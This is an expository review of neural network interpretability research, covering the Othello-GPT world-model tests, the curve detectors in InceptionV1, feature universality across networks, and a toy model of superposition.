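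They proposed two better tests. In the compression test, two move orders lead to the same board, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two games lead to different boards. If a continuation is legal on only one of those boards, the network should allow it after the game that led to that board and not after the other. The network allows a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

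They tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on about 140,000 championship games. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network makes that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
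| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They then had the networks play out whole games, sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one. With no replacements, both networks produced legal games. When each move had a 10% chance of replacement, 97% of the games from the network trained on random games were still legal, compared with 5% for the championship network.

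The compression score of zero may exaggerate the championship network's problem. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them may give a poor but legal move a probability close to the 1% threshold, and a small change could move it across. A single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method without them. But this sensitivity cannot explain the network's failure after moves are replaced, because only legality counts in that test. The two networks were trained on different kinds and numbers of games, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

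The probing and editing results come from networks trained on random games, the kind that passed the consistency tests. The bag-of-heuristics account also describes such a network, so local rules can produce behaviour that is almost fully consistent with one board.

### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. If a network has learned the board, it should draw on the board when it learns something new. They tested this as follows:

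1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 labelled positions.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other positions.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of labels, and check whether the network consistently gives the same label to identical boards and treats different boards differently.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore did not help the network treat identical boards alike, and it made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same.

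The networks were especially likely to merge boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real boards. They concluded that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move, and cited the bag-of-heuristics post in support.

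This is real evidence that the network lacks a board representation it can reuse for any purpose, but it has weaknesses. The Othello positions all came from ten-move openings that end in the same board, so they cover little of the game. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, so a sensible learner might give them similar labels even if it could tell them apart. Getting every square right is also a strict standard, since a probe that is right on 99.5% of squares would get all 64 right only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

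### Seven larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the hypothesis but criticise the earlier evidence for it. They argue that a probe can pick up spurious correlations and does not show how a network arranges information as a whole. In their view, probing therefore misses properties that a world model should capture, such as the spatial relations between squares.

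"Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis" tested GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on predicting Othello moves, training each model both from scratch and from a version pretrained on language. When trained on the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on the next move. Pretraining on language often made the models worse. With only 20,000 random games, the models trained from scratch were wrong 24% to 38% of the time.

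To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, then measured how similar the two sets were in direction. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They also found examples where the square whose representation was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. They regard these results as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

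The evidence does not support a claim that strong. The similarity scores compare models with each other, not with the real board. They come from models that still predicted many illegal moves after training on 20,000 games, and the results include no score for untrained models given the same games. Two models could have similar representations because they process the same moves, even if neither represents the board correctly. Neighbouring squares could also have similar representations because they tend to become playable at similar times. The study does show that very different architectures can learn to predict legal moves from game records alone.

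Yuan and Søgaard also report a result that is harder to reconcile with a reliable internal board. When they asked for two moves at once, the models trained on all the random games made errors 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. If the second move were as easy as the first, the error rate should have been below about 0.2%. They attribute the difficulty to planning ahead, but making a legal move requires no strategy. The random-game network that Vafa and colleagues tested could play whole games almost without error, so the two-move result may depend on how the models generated the moves.

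### Can many local rules be a world model?

Othello-GPT could not compute the board by applying the rules one move at a time. A game has up to 60 moves, and each board depends on the one before, but the network has only eight layers. After it computes the board for one move, too few layers remain to use that board for the next. One reader of the 2024 post made this point and concluded that the network has to work from partial information about earlier boards, which rules of thumb provide.

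Another reader argued that "many local rules" and "an algorithm" may describe the same thing. A fast circuit for adding numbers also consists of many simple local operations, and a compiled program that checks for legal moves looks like a long list of small checks. On this view, what matters is whether a short description could generate all the rules. In Othello, all 1,036 patterns fit one description, an empty square followed by a line of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Neurons that together cover most of these patterns come close to implementing that description, even though each works on only a few squares. Nobody has found a comparably complete set of neurons in the layers that build the board.

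Local rules and a world model conflict only if the rules map past moves directly to legal moves, without a shared representation of the board in between. The editing experiments count against that, because editing the board representation changes the predicted moves to match. So the two are compatible, but the world model is approximate and specialised for predicting the next move.

The network's errors could show how approximate its board representation is. A correct program would handle every position, whereas a set of heuristics should fail where several of them misfire together. The 2024 post suggested checking whether the network's rare illegal predictions come from such positions. Random games may contain too few of them, so a better test would search for legal games that make the heuristics fail, much as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses adversarial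 sequences.

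## Were InceptionV1's curve detectors described completely?

Researchers could check their Othello probes against the correct board, which follows from the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable list of what the image classifier InceptionV1 should represent, so Olah and colleagues had to argue for its features one family at a time. They began with curve detectors because these fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted.

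The family consists of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of the network. Each responds to curves that face a particular direction, typically with a radius of around 60 pixels. Curves can face any direction through a full 360°, because a U turned halfway round becomes an arch, whereas the orientations of a straight line repeat every 180°.

### Seven arguments for ten neurons

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The team developed the arguments further in *Curve Detectors* and then in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which studies how the network builds the neurons.

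1. Feature visualisation adjusts an image step by step until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the team pushed the procedure to produce varied images.
2. The photographs that made a neuron fire most strongly contained curves facing its preferred way. Photographs that made it fire moderately contained flatter or tilted curves.
3. The team drew artificial curves with many orientations, radii and colours. Some of them made a neuron fire 24 standard deviations above its average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects.
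4. When the team rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's response faded and its neighbour's grew. A plot of response against angle, called a tuning curve, shows a single bump for each neuron.
5. The weights leading into the neurons contain a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
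7. The team set the weights of a small network by hand, following its account of the method, and produced similar neurons.

Each full curve detector in mixed3b is connected to each of the cruder curve detectors in the previous layer by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When the two detectors respond to similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the full detector fires when the cruder detectors detect short pieces of curve at the right places along an arc. When the two respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the full detector.

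The hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the weights the team understood are enough to produce the curve response, but weaker evidence that no other weights matter. The trained neurons also have many small weights whose role the team did not understand, and a comparison on drawn curves cannot show how those weights affect the response to other images.

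### The images that did not fit

Images were the hardest evidence to interpret. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labeled more than 800 of them by hand as curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve or no curve, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had fired on each. His labels matched the neuron's activation well, and the neuron fired most strongly on curves.

However, strong responses are very rare. The neuron fires on about 11% of image patches, and usually weakly. It seems to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata would label as curves. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors, so it did not publish an estimate of how many curves the neuron detects.

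The researchers also weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, to estimate what contributes most to the neuron's total output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of it. To explain much of the rest, they drew a picture of what the previous layer responded to in each image, and many of these pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the neuron's main inputs are cruder curve and line detectors, so a picture of what they respond to would tend to contain curves anyway.

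Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the neurons might have a rare second trigger, but later studies of them have not reported a strong one.

*Curve Detectors* argues that if every kind of experiment agrees, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". This is a fair argument about what a given neuron does, but each experiment starts with a neuron that someone has already picked out, so none could find a curve feature spread over several neurons.

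### Orientations that had no neuron

The original articles claim that the ten neurons together cover every orientation, which is easy to check with a radial tuning plot. The angle around the plot is the orientation of a drawn curve, and the distance from the centre is a neuron's response to it, in standard deviations. Each neuron looks like a petal pointing in its preferred direction, and an orientation that no neuron covers leaves a gap.

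The plot in *Curve Detectors* has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team pointed out these gaps and explained that "double curve detectors", neurons that each respond to curves at two very different orientations, help to fill them.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined this layer with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features that can each combine several neurons. A training penalty keeps most features inactive at any one image position. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each training image, favouring positions with large activations because most of the others show plain background. The dictionary for mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layer has neurons.

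Gorton then drew artificial curves, as the original team had, and plotted how the features responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations in the gaps, so the new radial plot has peaks in several places where the old one had none.

One of the double curve detectors, neuron 359, split mainly into three features. Two responded to a single orientation each, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature came from a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single-orientation features grew, which supports this. The simplest reading is that the network stores two curve features partly in one neuron.

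Gorton called the paper "a very early report" that offers examples rather than a systematic survey. The new features have also passed fewer tests than the original neurons. Gorton did not trace the weights that build them, show which later neurons use them, or rebuild them by hand.

The original account was incomplete. Its descriptions of individual neurons hold up, but its claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation does not, and the gaps were visible in the team's own plot. Gorton's result still supports a more general claim by the same team. Olah and colleagues had defined features as directions, with single neurons as a convenient special case, and the new detectors are directions that combine several neurons.

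### One continuous curve representation

Suppose one neuron prefers curves at 0°, its neighbour prefers 60°, and both respond weakly at 30°. A weighted sum of the two can peak at 30° even though the network has no unit for that orientation. By changing the weights, a researcher could place a "detector" almost anywhere in the gap between them. The number of curve detectors would then depend on how finely the method divides the circle.

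Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue for something close to this in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of directions that switch on and off together. The overall size of a block's activity shows whether a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the concept it is. For curves, the size would show whether there is a curve and the position would show which way it faces.

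Fel and colleagues trained a version in which the directions inside a block are at right angles, and allowed 16 directions per block, many more than a circle needs. One block responded to curves at all orientations. On the radial plot it forms a single connected region, whereas neurons and SAE features form separate petals. They conclude that both older descriptions are fragments of one continuous representation, and that the tools caused the fragmentation.

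As a drawn curve turns through 360°, the block's activity moves along a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of waves, called harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ_ω [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)]

Here θ is the curve's orientation, ω is the number of times the wave repeats in a full turn, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed directions in the block. The formula omits a constant. The waves with ω = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total. Each wave needs two dimensions, so most of the variation lies in about six dimensions. Because enough waves can fit any loop, Fel and colleagues compared the result with a random baseline, and they report that the block's pattern is far from random.

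The second harmonic could explain an old puzzle. In layers before mixed3b, the original team had found curve detectors that also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°. The team called these responses echoes. Because the wave with ω = 2 repeats twice in a full turn, it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned halfway round:

cos(2(θ + 180°)) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos(2θ)

This wave therefore records the line a curve lies along but not the side it bends towards. Fel and colleagues say that the neurons with a 180° pattern respond to it. The table uses four made-up neurons to show how different mixtures of the waves produce different kinds of neuron. Each response is a fraction of that neuron's peak, with negative values set to zero.

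| What the neuron reads | 0° from peak | 30° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmonic only | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| First three, equally | 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First, plus twice the second | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An equal mixture of three waves gives a narrow detector with one peak, like the neurons in mixed3b. More weight on the second wave produces an echo. A single loop can thus account for both types.

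However, this explanation doesn't easily fit the layers where echoes appear. *Curve Detectors* reports echoes in the two layers before mixed3b and none in mixed3b itself. If the block describes mixed3b, neurons in earlier layers cannot read from it. They would need their own loops, with a stronger second harmonic. Measuring the harmonics in each layer would test this.

The harmonics are also doubtful evidence for a loop over a set of detectors. If a ring of evenly spaced neurons has tuning curves that are copies of one bump, their joint activity necessarily forms a loop, and the shape of the bump fixes the share of each harmonic. Narrower bumps put more of the variation into the higher harmonics. Ten fairly narrow detectors would therefore produce a loop with strong second and third harmonics anyway, and saying that the neurons "read from" the loop adds little about cause and effect.

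The best argument for the block is that it replaces many separate features. Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of the activations in DINOv3, a newer vision model. On artificial data they built from known shapes such as circles and spheres, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. This confirms that autoencoders break up continuous shapes when the data contains them. But the researchers generated the data according to the assumption behind their method, so the test cannot show that InceptionV1 is built this way.

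They did not intervene on the block in InceptionV1. They describe all their work before the final experiments, which steer an image generator, as "purely statistical". A direct test would move the activations part of the way around the loop and check whether the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer respond as though the curve itself had rotated. Until someone does this, the block is a promising alternative explanation of undisputed measurements.

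### Branch specialization

From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with different filter sizes, such as 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, and joins their outputs. In 2021 Voss and colleagues, from the same group as the curve work, reported that related neurons tend to gather in one branch, a pattern they called branch specialization. In mixed3b, the curve detectors are concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch.

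To save computing time, Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder on the 5 × 5 branch alone, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later experiment with an autoencoder for the whole layer showed that this expectation was too optimistic. The most specialized feature had about 80% of its positive weights in the 5 × 5 branch, other features had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features.

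This confirms the specialization of curve detectors, but only as a tendency. It also affects the search for missing detectors, because an autoencoder trained on one branch can overlook features that depend on several branches. Gorton notes that the features already found remain valid.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, took the question to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on a whole layer and allowed exactly 32 features to be active at a time. The features in the 5 × 5 branches seemed to follow a progression:

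| Layer | Typical features in the 5 × 5 branch |
|---|---|
| mixed4a | Complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suggested |
| mixed4b | Animals in particular poses or positions |
| mixed4c | A mixture of poses and general animal features |
| mixed4d and mixed4e | Particular species, especially breeds of dog |

Colour features in mixed4d had much of their weight in the 1 × 1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a path from mixed4b features for animals facing left or right, through a general animal feature in mixed4c, to features for dogs' legs and fluffy white fur in mixed4d. For each of these features, the largest contribution came from neurons in the 5 × 5 branch.

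The evidence consists of selected examples, and the threshold for calling a feature specialized is generous. Bozoukov counts the mixed4c feature on this path as specialized with only around 40% of its weight in the 5 × 5 branch. In mixed4d, animal features had between 40% and 60% of their weight in that branch, and Bozoukov concludes from this that the 5 × 5 neurons represent most of these features' content. These shares could still be well above chance, because the branch may contain only a small part of a layer's neurons, but Bozoukov does not compare them with the share that a random direction would have. The claim that specialization continues into later layers is plausible, and counting how many of all the features exceed that baseline would test it properly.

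### Who has checked the curve detectors independently?

Nearly all of this work examines a single trained network. Gorton, Bozoukov, and Fel and colleagues used new tools on the same InceptionV1 that the original team had studied. The teams are also connected, since Gorton thanks Olah for feedback and Cammarata worked on both the first curve papers and the newest one. The agreement between these studies shows that the measurements are repeatable, but not whether the gaps, the double curve detectors or the proportions of the harmonics are typical of vision networks or accidents of one training run.

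Even repeating the measurements requires care. Gorton found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 had small differences from the original in one normalisation step that significantly changed the network's behaviour, and corrected them before starting.

Evidence from outside the group includes *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018), which reported that units in an image classifier respond to shapes much as cells do in V4, a visual area of the brain. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in several other networks, though how closely those match is a separate question.

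To replicate the work, an independent team would train several networks from different random starting weights, including some that are not of the Inception type. It would decide in advance how strong and how narrow a response must be to count as curve detection, and apply the same test to every neuron and to networks with random weights. Then it would examine the gaps in the radial plots. If the gaps fell at different orientations in each network while one block still covered the full circle, that would favour the continuous reading, because the positions of individual detectors would be accidental. If the gaps always fell at the same orientations, the cause would more likely be the training photographs or the architecture, and the individual detectors would deserve more attention.

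## Do different vision networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. Curve detectors found in only one network could be an accident of its training. If the strongest form of universality is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in any network. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models stop changing every year.

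Weak universality is the claim that separately trained networks represent much the same information, at least in their early layers, though they may divide it among their neurons differently. Strong universality is the claim that they learn the same individual neurons, connected in the same circuits. The 2020 proposal lies between the two because it includes circuits but allows a feature to be a combination of neurons.

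### Two features in a handful of networks

Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors fire where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. The team had also seen a few low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled images.

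They called this evidence anecdotal and said better evidence would come from characterising several features, showing that they form in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses would not be enough, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same photographs.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) took the comparison further for one feature. It describes fifteen of these detectors in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 and similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. It then splits the detectors' input weights into two parts. In InceptionV1, one part connects to earlier neurons that respond to fine detail, and the other to neurons that respond to smooth areas. A detector adds the fine-detail signal on one side of its patch and subtracts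 it on the other, and does the reverse with the smooth signal. AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 had the same arrangement, which is the best early evidence that vision networks share a circuit as well as a feature.

For InceptionV1, the researchers had checked their interpretation with photographs and artificial patterns. For the other networks, they identified the neurons and the two parts of the weights mainly from feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that make a unit fire strongly. Olah and colleagues also used feature visualisations to present their matches in other networks. The evidence for universality therefore depended much more on these images than the evidence for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which included them as one of seven arguments.

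### How far can feature visualisations be trusted?

A feature visualisation starts as random noise, which a program repeatedly adjusts by calculating how changing each pixel would affect the unit. This alone produces noisy images, so researchers add constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image as it develops. Olah and colleagues valued the result as causal evidence, because everything in the image is there to make the unit fire. A photograph may include details that don't affect the unit. For example, a unit that fires for photographs of dogs' faces may respond only to the eyes.

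Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants saw either these images or photographs as references for a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it. They did better with photographs, even on units that the method's developers had singled out as easy to interpret.

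Photographs might have had an advantage because the question was about photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose a task that should suit synthetic images better. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit, made two versions with a square covered in different places, and asked which version would excite the unit more. Someone who knew what caused the unit to fire should be able to tell.

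| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs (2020) | Correct choice between two covered versions (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

The range in the second row also includes mixed sets of images and photographs blurred except for one patch. Synthetic images helped in both experiments, but never clearly more than photographs. The results are averages over many units, so they do not cast doubt on any particular curve detector. However, they suggest that a visualisation alone is a poor way to identify a unit in an unfamiliar network.

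Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely disconnected from what a unit does. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 that works like this:

1. An added classifier tells photographs from visualisations, including half-finished ones. It is right 99.49% of the time.
2. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of a unit that detects feathers.
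3. When the input is a visualisation, it passes on the response of a unit that detects doughnuts.

The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When the team did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

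Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class of object. For each earlier layer, they compared the activity caused by a class's visualisation with the activity caused by photographs of that class. In the first two-thirds of the network, the two differed about as much as the activity caused by photographs of two unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

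They concluded that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", but the experiment does not support so broad a claim because it did not include early units such as curve detectors. A picture made for the last layer passes through the whole network, and its fine detail need not resemble that of a photograph. A picture made for a curve detector passes through only a few layers, so there is less room for the network to process it differently from a photograph.

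Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a unit's response is highest and lowest does not guarantee any knowledge of its other responses. Two units could both reach 1 for the same drawing of a curve and 0 for the same blank image, yet one could stay near 0.1 for ordinary photographs while the other stayed near 0.9. A guarantee is a demanding standard, and the result holds even for a simple weighted sum of two inputs. A visualisation can still be a useful clue about an unknown unit. They recommend using visualisations to explore and not to confirm, whereas the early comparisons between networks used them largely for confirmation.

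### Matching neurons by their responses

Researchers can compare two networks without these images by running both on the same inputs and correlating the responses of their units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this in *Convergent Learning* (2015), five years before the universality claim. (A different Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT.) They trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached nearly the same accuracy. For each unit in one network, they found the most correlated unit in the same layer of another.

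| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second convolutional layer, where most units have a counterpart. Olah and colleagues' examples therefore come from a part of the network where matches are relatively common, and they provide little evidence about later layers.

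A unit without a match may still carry information that the other network has. One network might use six units to represent variation among faces while another uses five, leaving one unit unmatched. The 2015 team therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units seemed to represent the same information even when the individual units differed, which is weak universality. In the three later layers the predictions were poor, and the team could not tell whether the networks differed or the method had failed.

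Those networks had the same design and training task. Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared eight vision models with different designs and tasks, including three that generate images. They ran generated images through the other models and kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five closest matches. Combining the pairs across models typically left about 50 shared concepts, such as outlines, the colour red and parts of a face. That is few for networks with thousands of units each, but the models were trained very differently.

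The matching rule has a weakness, because it always finds something. The most highly correlated pair in any comparison will be each other's closest match, even if the correlation is low. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, added the missing baseline by applying a stricter version of the rule to untrained networks. It found few matches, and their number did not grow steadily with the size of the network. In trained networks it did:

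number of shared neurons ≈ c × Nᵅ

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant that depends on the models, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. The pattern held in vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters and, separately, in language models with up to 30 billion.

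The 2026 paper's explanation is that networks give their most important features their own neurons, and these recur across networks. The remaining neurons mix many features, differently in each network. If this is right, two networks could share many features that comparing single neurons would miss, which would be weak universality without strong universality.

Language models show a similar split. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a counterpart in the other versions. These neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some switch off attention heads, and others change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

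*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the model's loss, so this minority of neurons affects predictions. The GPT-2 percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2015 because the studies used different networks and different tests for matching neurons.

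### Is InceptionV1 typical?

A larger network might have room to give each feature its own unit, which could make it easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the choice between two photographs with nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. The experiment used 84 randomly chosen units from each model and more than 1,900 participants.

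With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the most recent designs did worse. Scores also fell sharply when the two photographs differed less in how strongly they excited the unit. Photographs helped more than synthetic images wherever both were tested.

This suggests that InceptionV1 was a favourable place to look for clean features, but it does not refute universality, since a unit can recur in many networks and still be hard to describe. The visualisation method was also a poor basis for comparing networks, because its developers had tuned it mainly on InceptionV1. A muddled image from another network could result from the method's settings rather than a missing feature.

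The 2026 paper reports that shared neurons respond to a narrower range of inputs as models grow, which seems to conflict with the flat scores. Both results can hold if shared neurons are a shrinking minority, because a random sample would contain mostly neurons that aren't shared. The size ranges also barely overlap, since the largest model in the 2023 study is about as big as the smallest vision models in the 2026 paper.

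### Comparing features instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders should work better than neurons for comparing networks, since they are designed to recover features that neurons mix together. But Gorton and Bozoukov trained theirs only on InceptionV1, so their results cannot show what other vision networks learn.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared dictionaries from Pythia-70m, a small transformer, and Mamba-130m, a small language model that has no attention heads and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the Pythia feature that overlapped with it most on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. The overlap is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They report that 99.98% of the Mamba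 features are strongly aligned with a Pythia feature and present this as preliminary support for universality.

"Strongly aligned" here means an overlap above 0.35, and the highest overlap Nagaraj and colleagues found was 0.41. If two features each fired on 1,000 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 would mean they fired together on about 580 of them. The researchers took the cut-off from the same scores they were judging, and they leave a baseline of random pairs to future work. That baseline matters because two unrelated features that each fired on half of all tokens would overlap by about 0.33. Choosing the best of 32,768 candidates also raises the score chance can produce. Nagaraj and colleagues say that another team, using correlation instead of overlap, also found broad agreement between Mamba and Pythia. Their own figure is weak evidence for either kind of universality.

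### Weak and strong universality

There is good evidence for weak universality in the early layers of vision networks. Separately trained copies of one design have similar units or small groups of units there, and networks of different designs share more units than untrained ones do. It is unclear how much vision networks share in later layers, because unit-by-unit matching often fails there and the attempt to match groups of units was inconclusive.

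Later work supports strong universality for only a minority of neurons, and that minority is a smaller share of larger networks. There is little evidence for or against universality in circuits. Correlation studies compare when units fire, not how the network computes their responses. The networks trained on group operations had similar neurons, but researchers disagreed about the algorithm. The weights behind high-low frequency detectors are still the clearest example of a shared circuit in vision, but they cover a single early feature in a few networks. Researchers could extend this by checking whether matched units in later layers also have similar incoming weights, using networks with random weights as a baseline.

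## What was the first evidence for superposition, and what else could explain it?

Comparisons of single neurons across networks often fail because many neurons mix several features. Superposition is the usual explanation for this mixing. The case for it has three parts with very different levels of support: an observation that many neurons respond to unrelated things, a demonstration that squeezing features into too few dimensions can produce such neurons, and an inference that language models have them for that reason.

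The observation that some neurons respond to unrelated things is the most secure part of the evidence. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives more examples from that network and from GPT2-Medium, and cites others from the brain and from networks trained on both images and text. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

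They also argued that features must outnumber neurons, because language models know about people who are only slightly famous, and there are presumably more such people than neurons. A network that gave every feature its own neuron would have to ignore most features. This argument does not show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, or that training would lead it to do so, so they built a toy model to test both.

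### Two features in one dimension

The toy model's input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns Wᵢ are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between pairs of directions, so they give the amount by which each feature leaks into the others' outputs. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

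L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. (These are not the Shi and colleagues who tested circuits statistically.) The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. In the second case, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

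| Input | Probability | h | Output | Error, opposite directions | Error, second feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are present, so the average error is 2p². Dropping one feature causes an error whenever that feature is present, so the average error is p. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1, respectively. At 1%, they are 0.0002 and 0.01, a fiftyfold difference. Superposition is useful for rare features because they seldom occur together.

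By this calculation, opposite directions give a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that a network could reduce the error on a dropped feature to p(1 − p) by always guessing its average value, which lowers the crossover point to 1/3.

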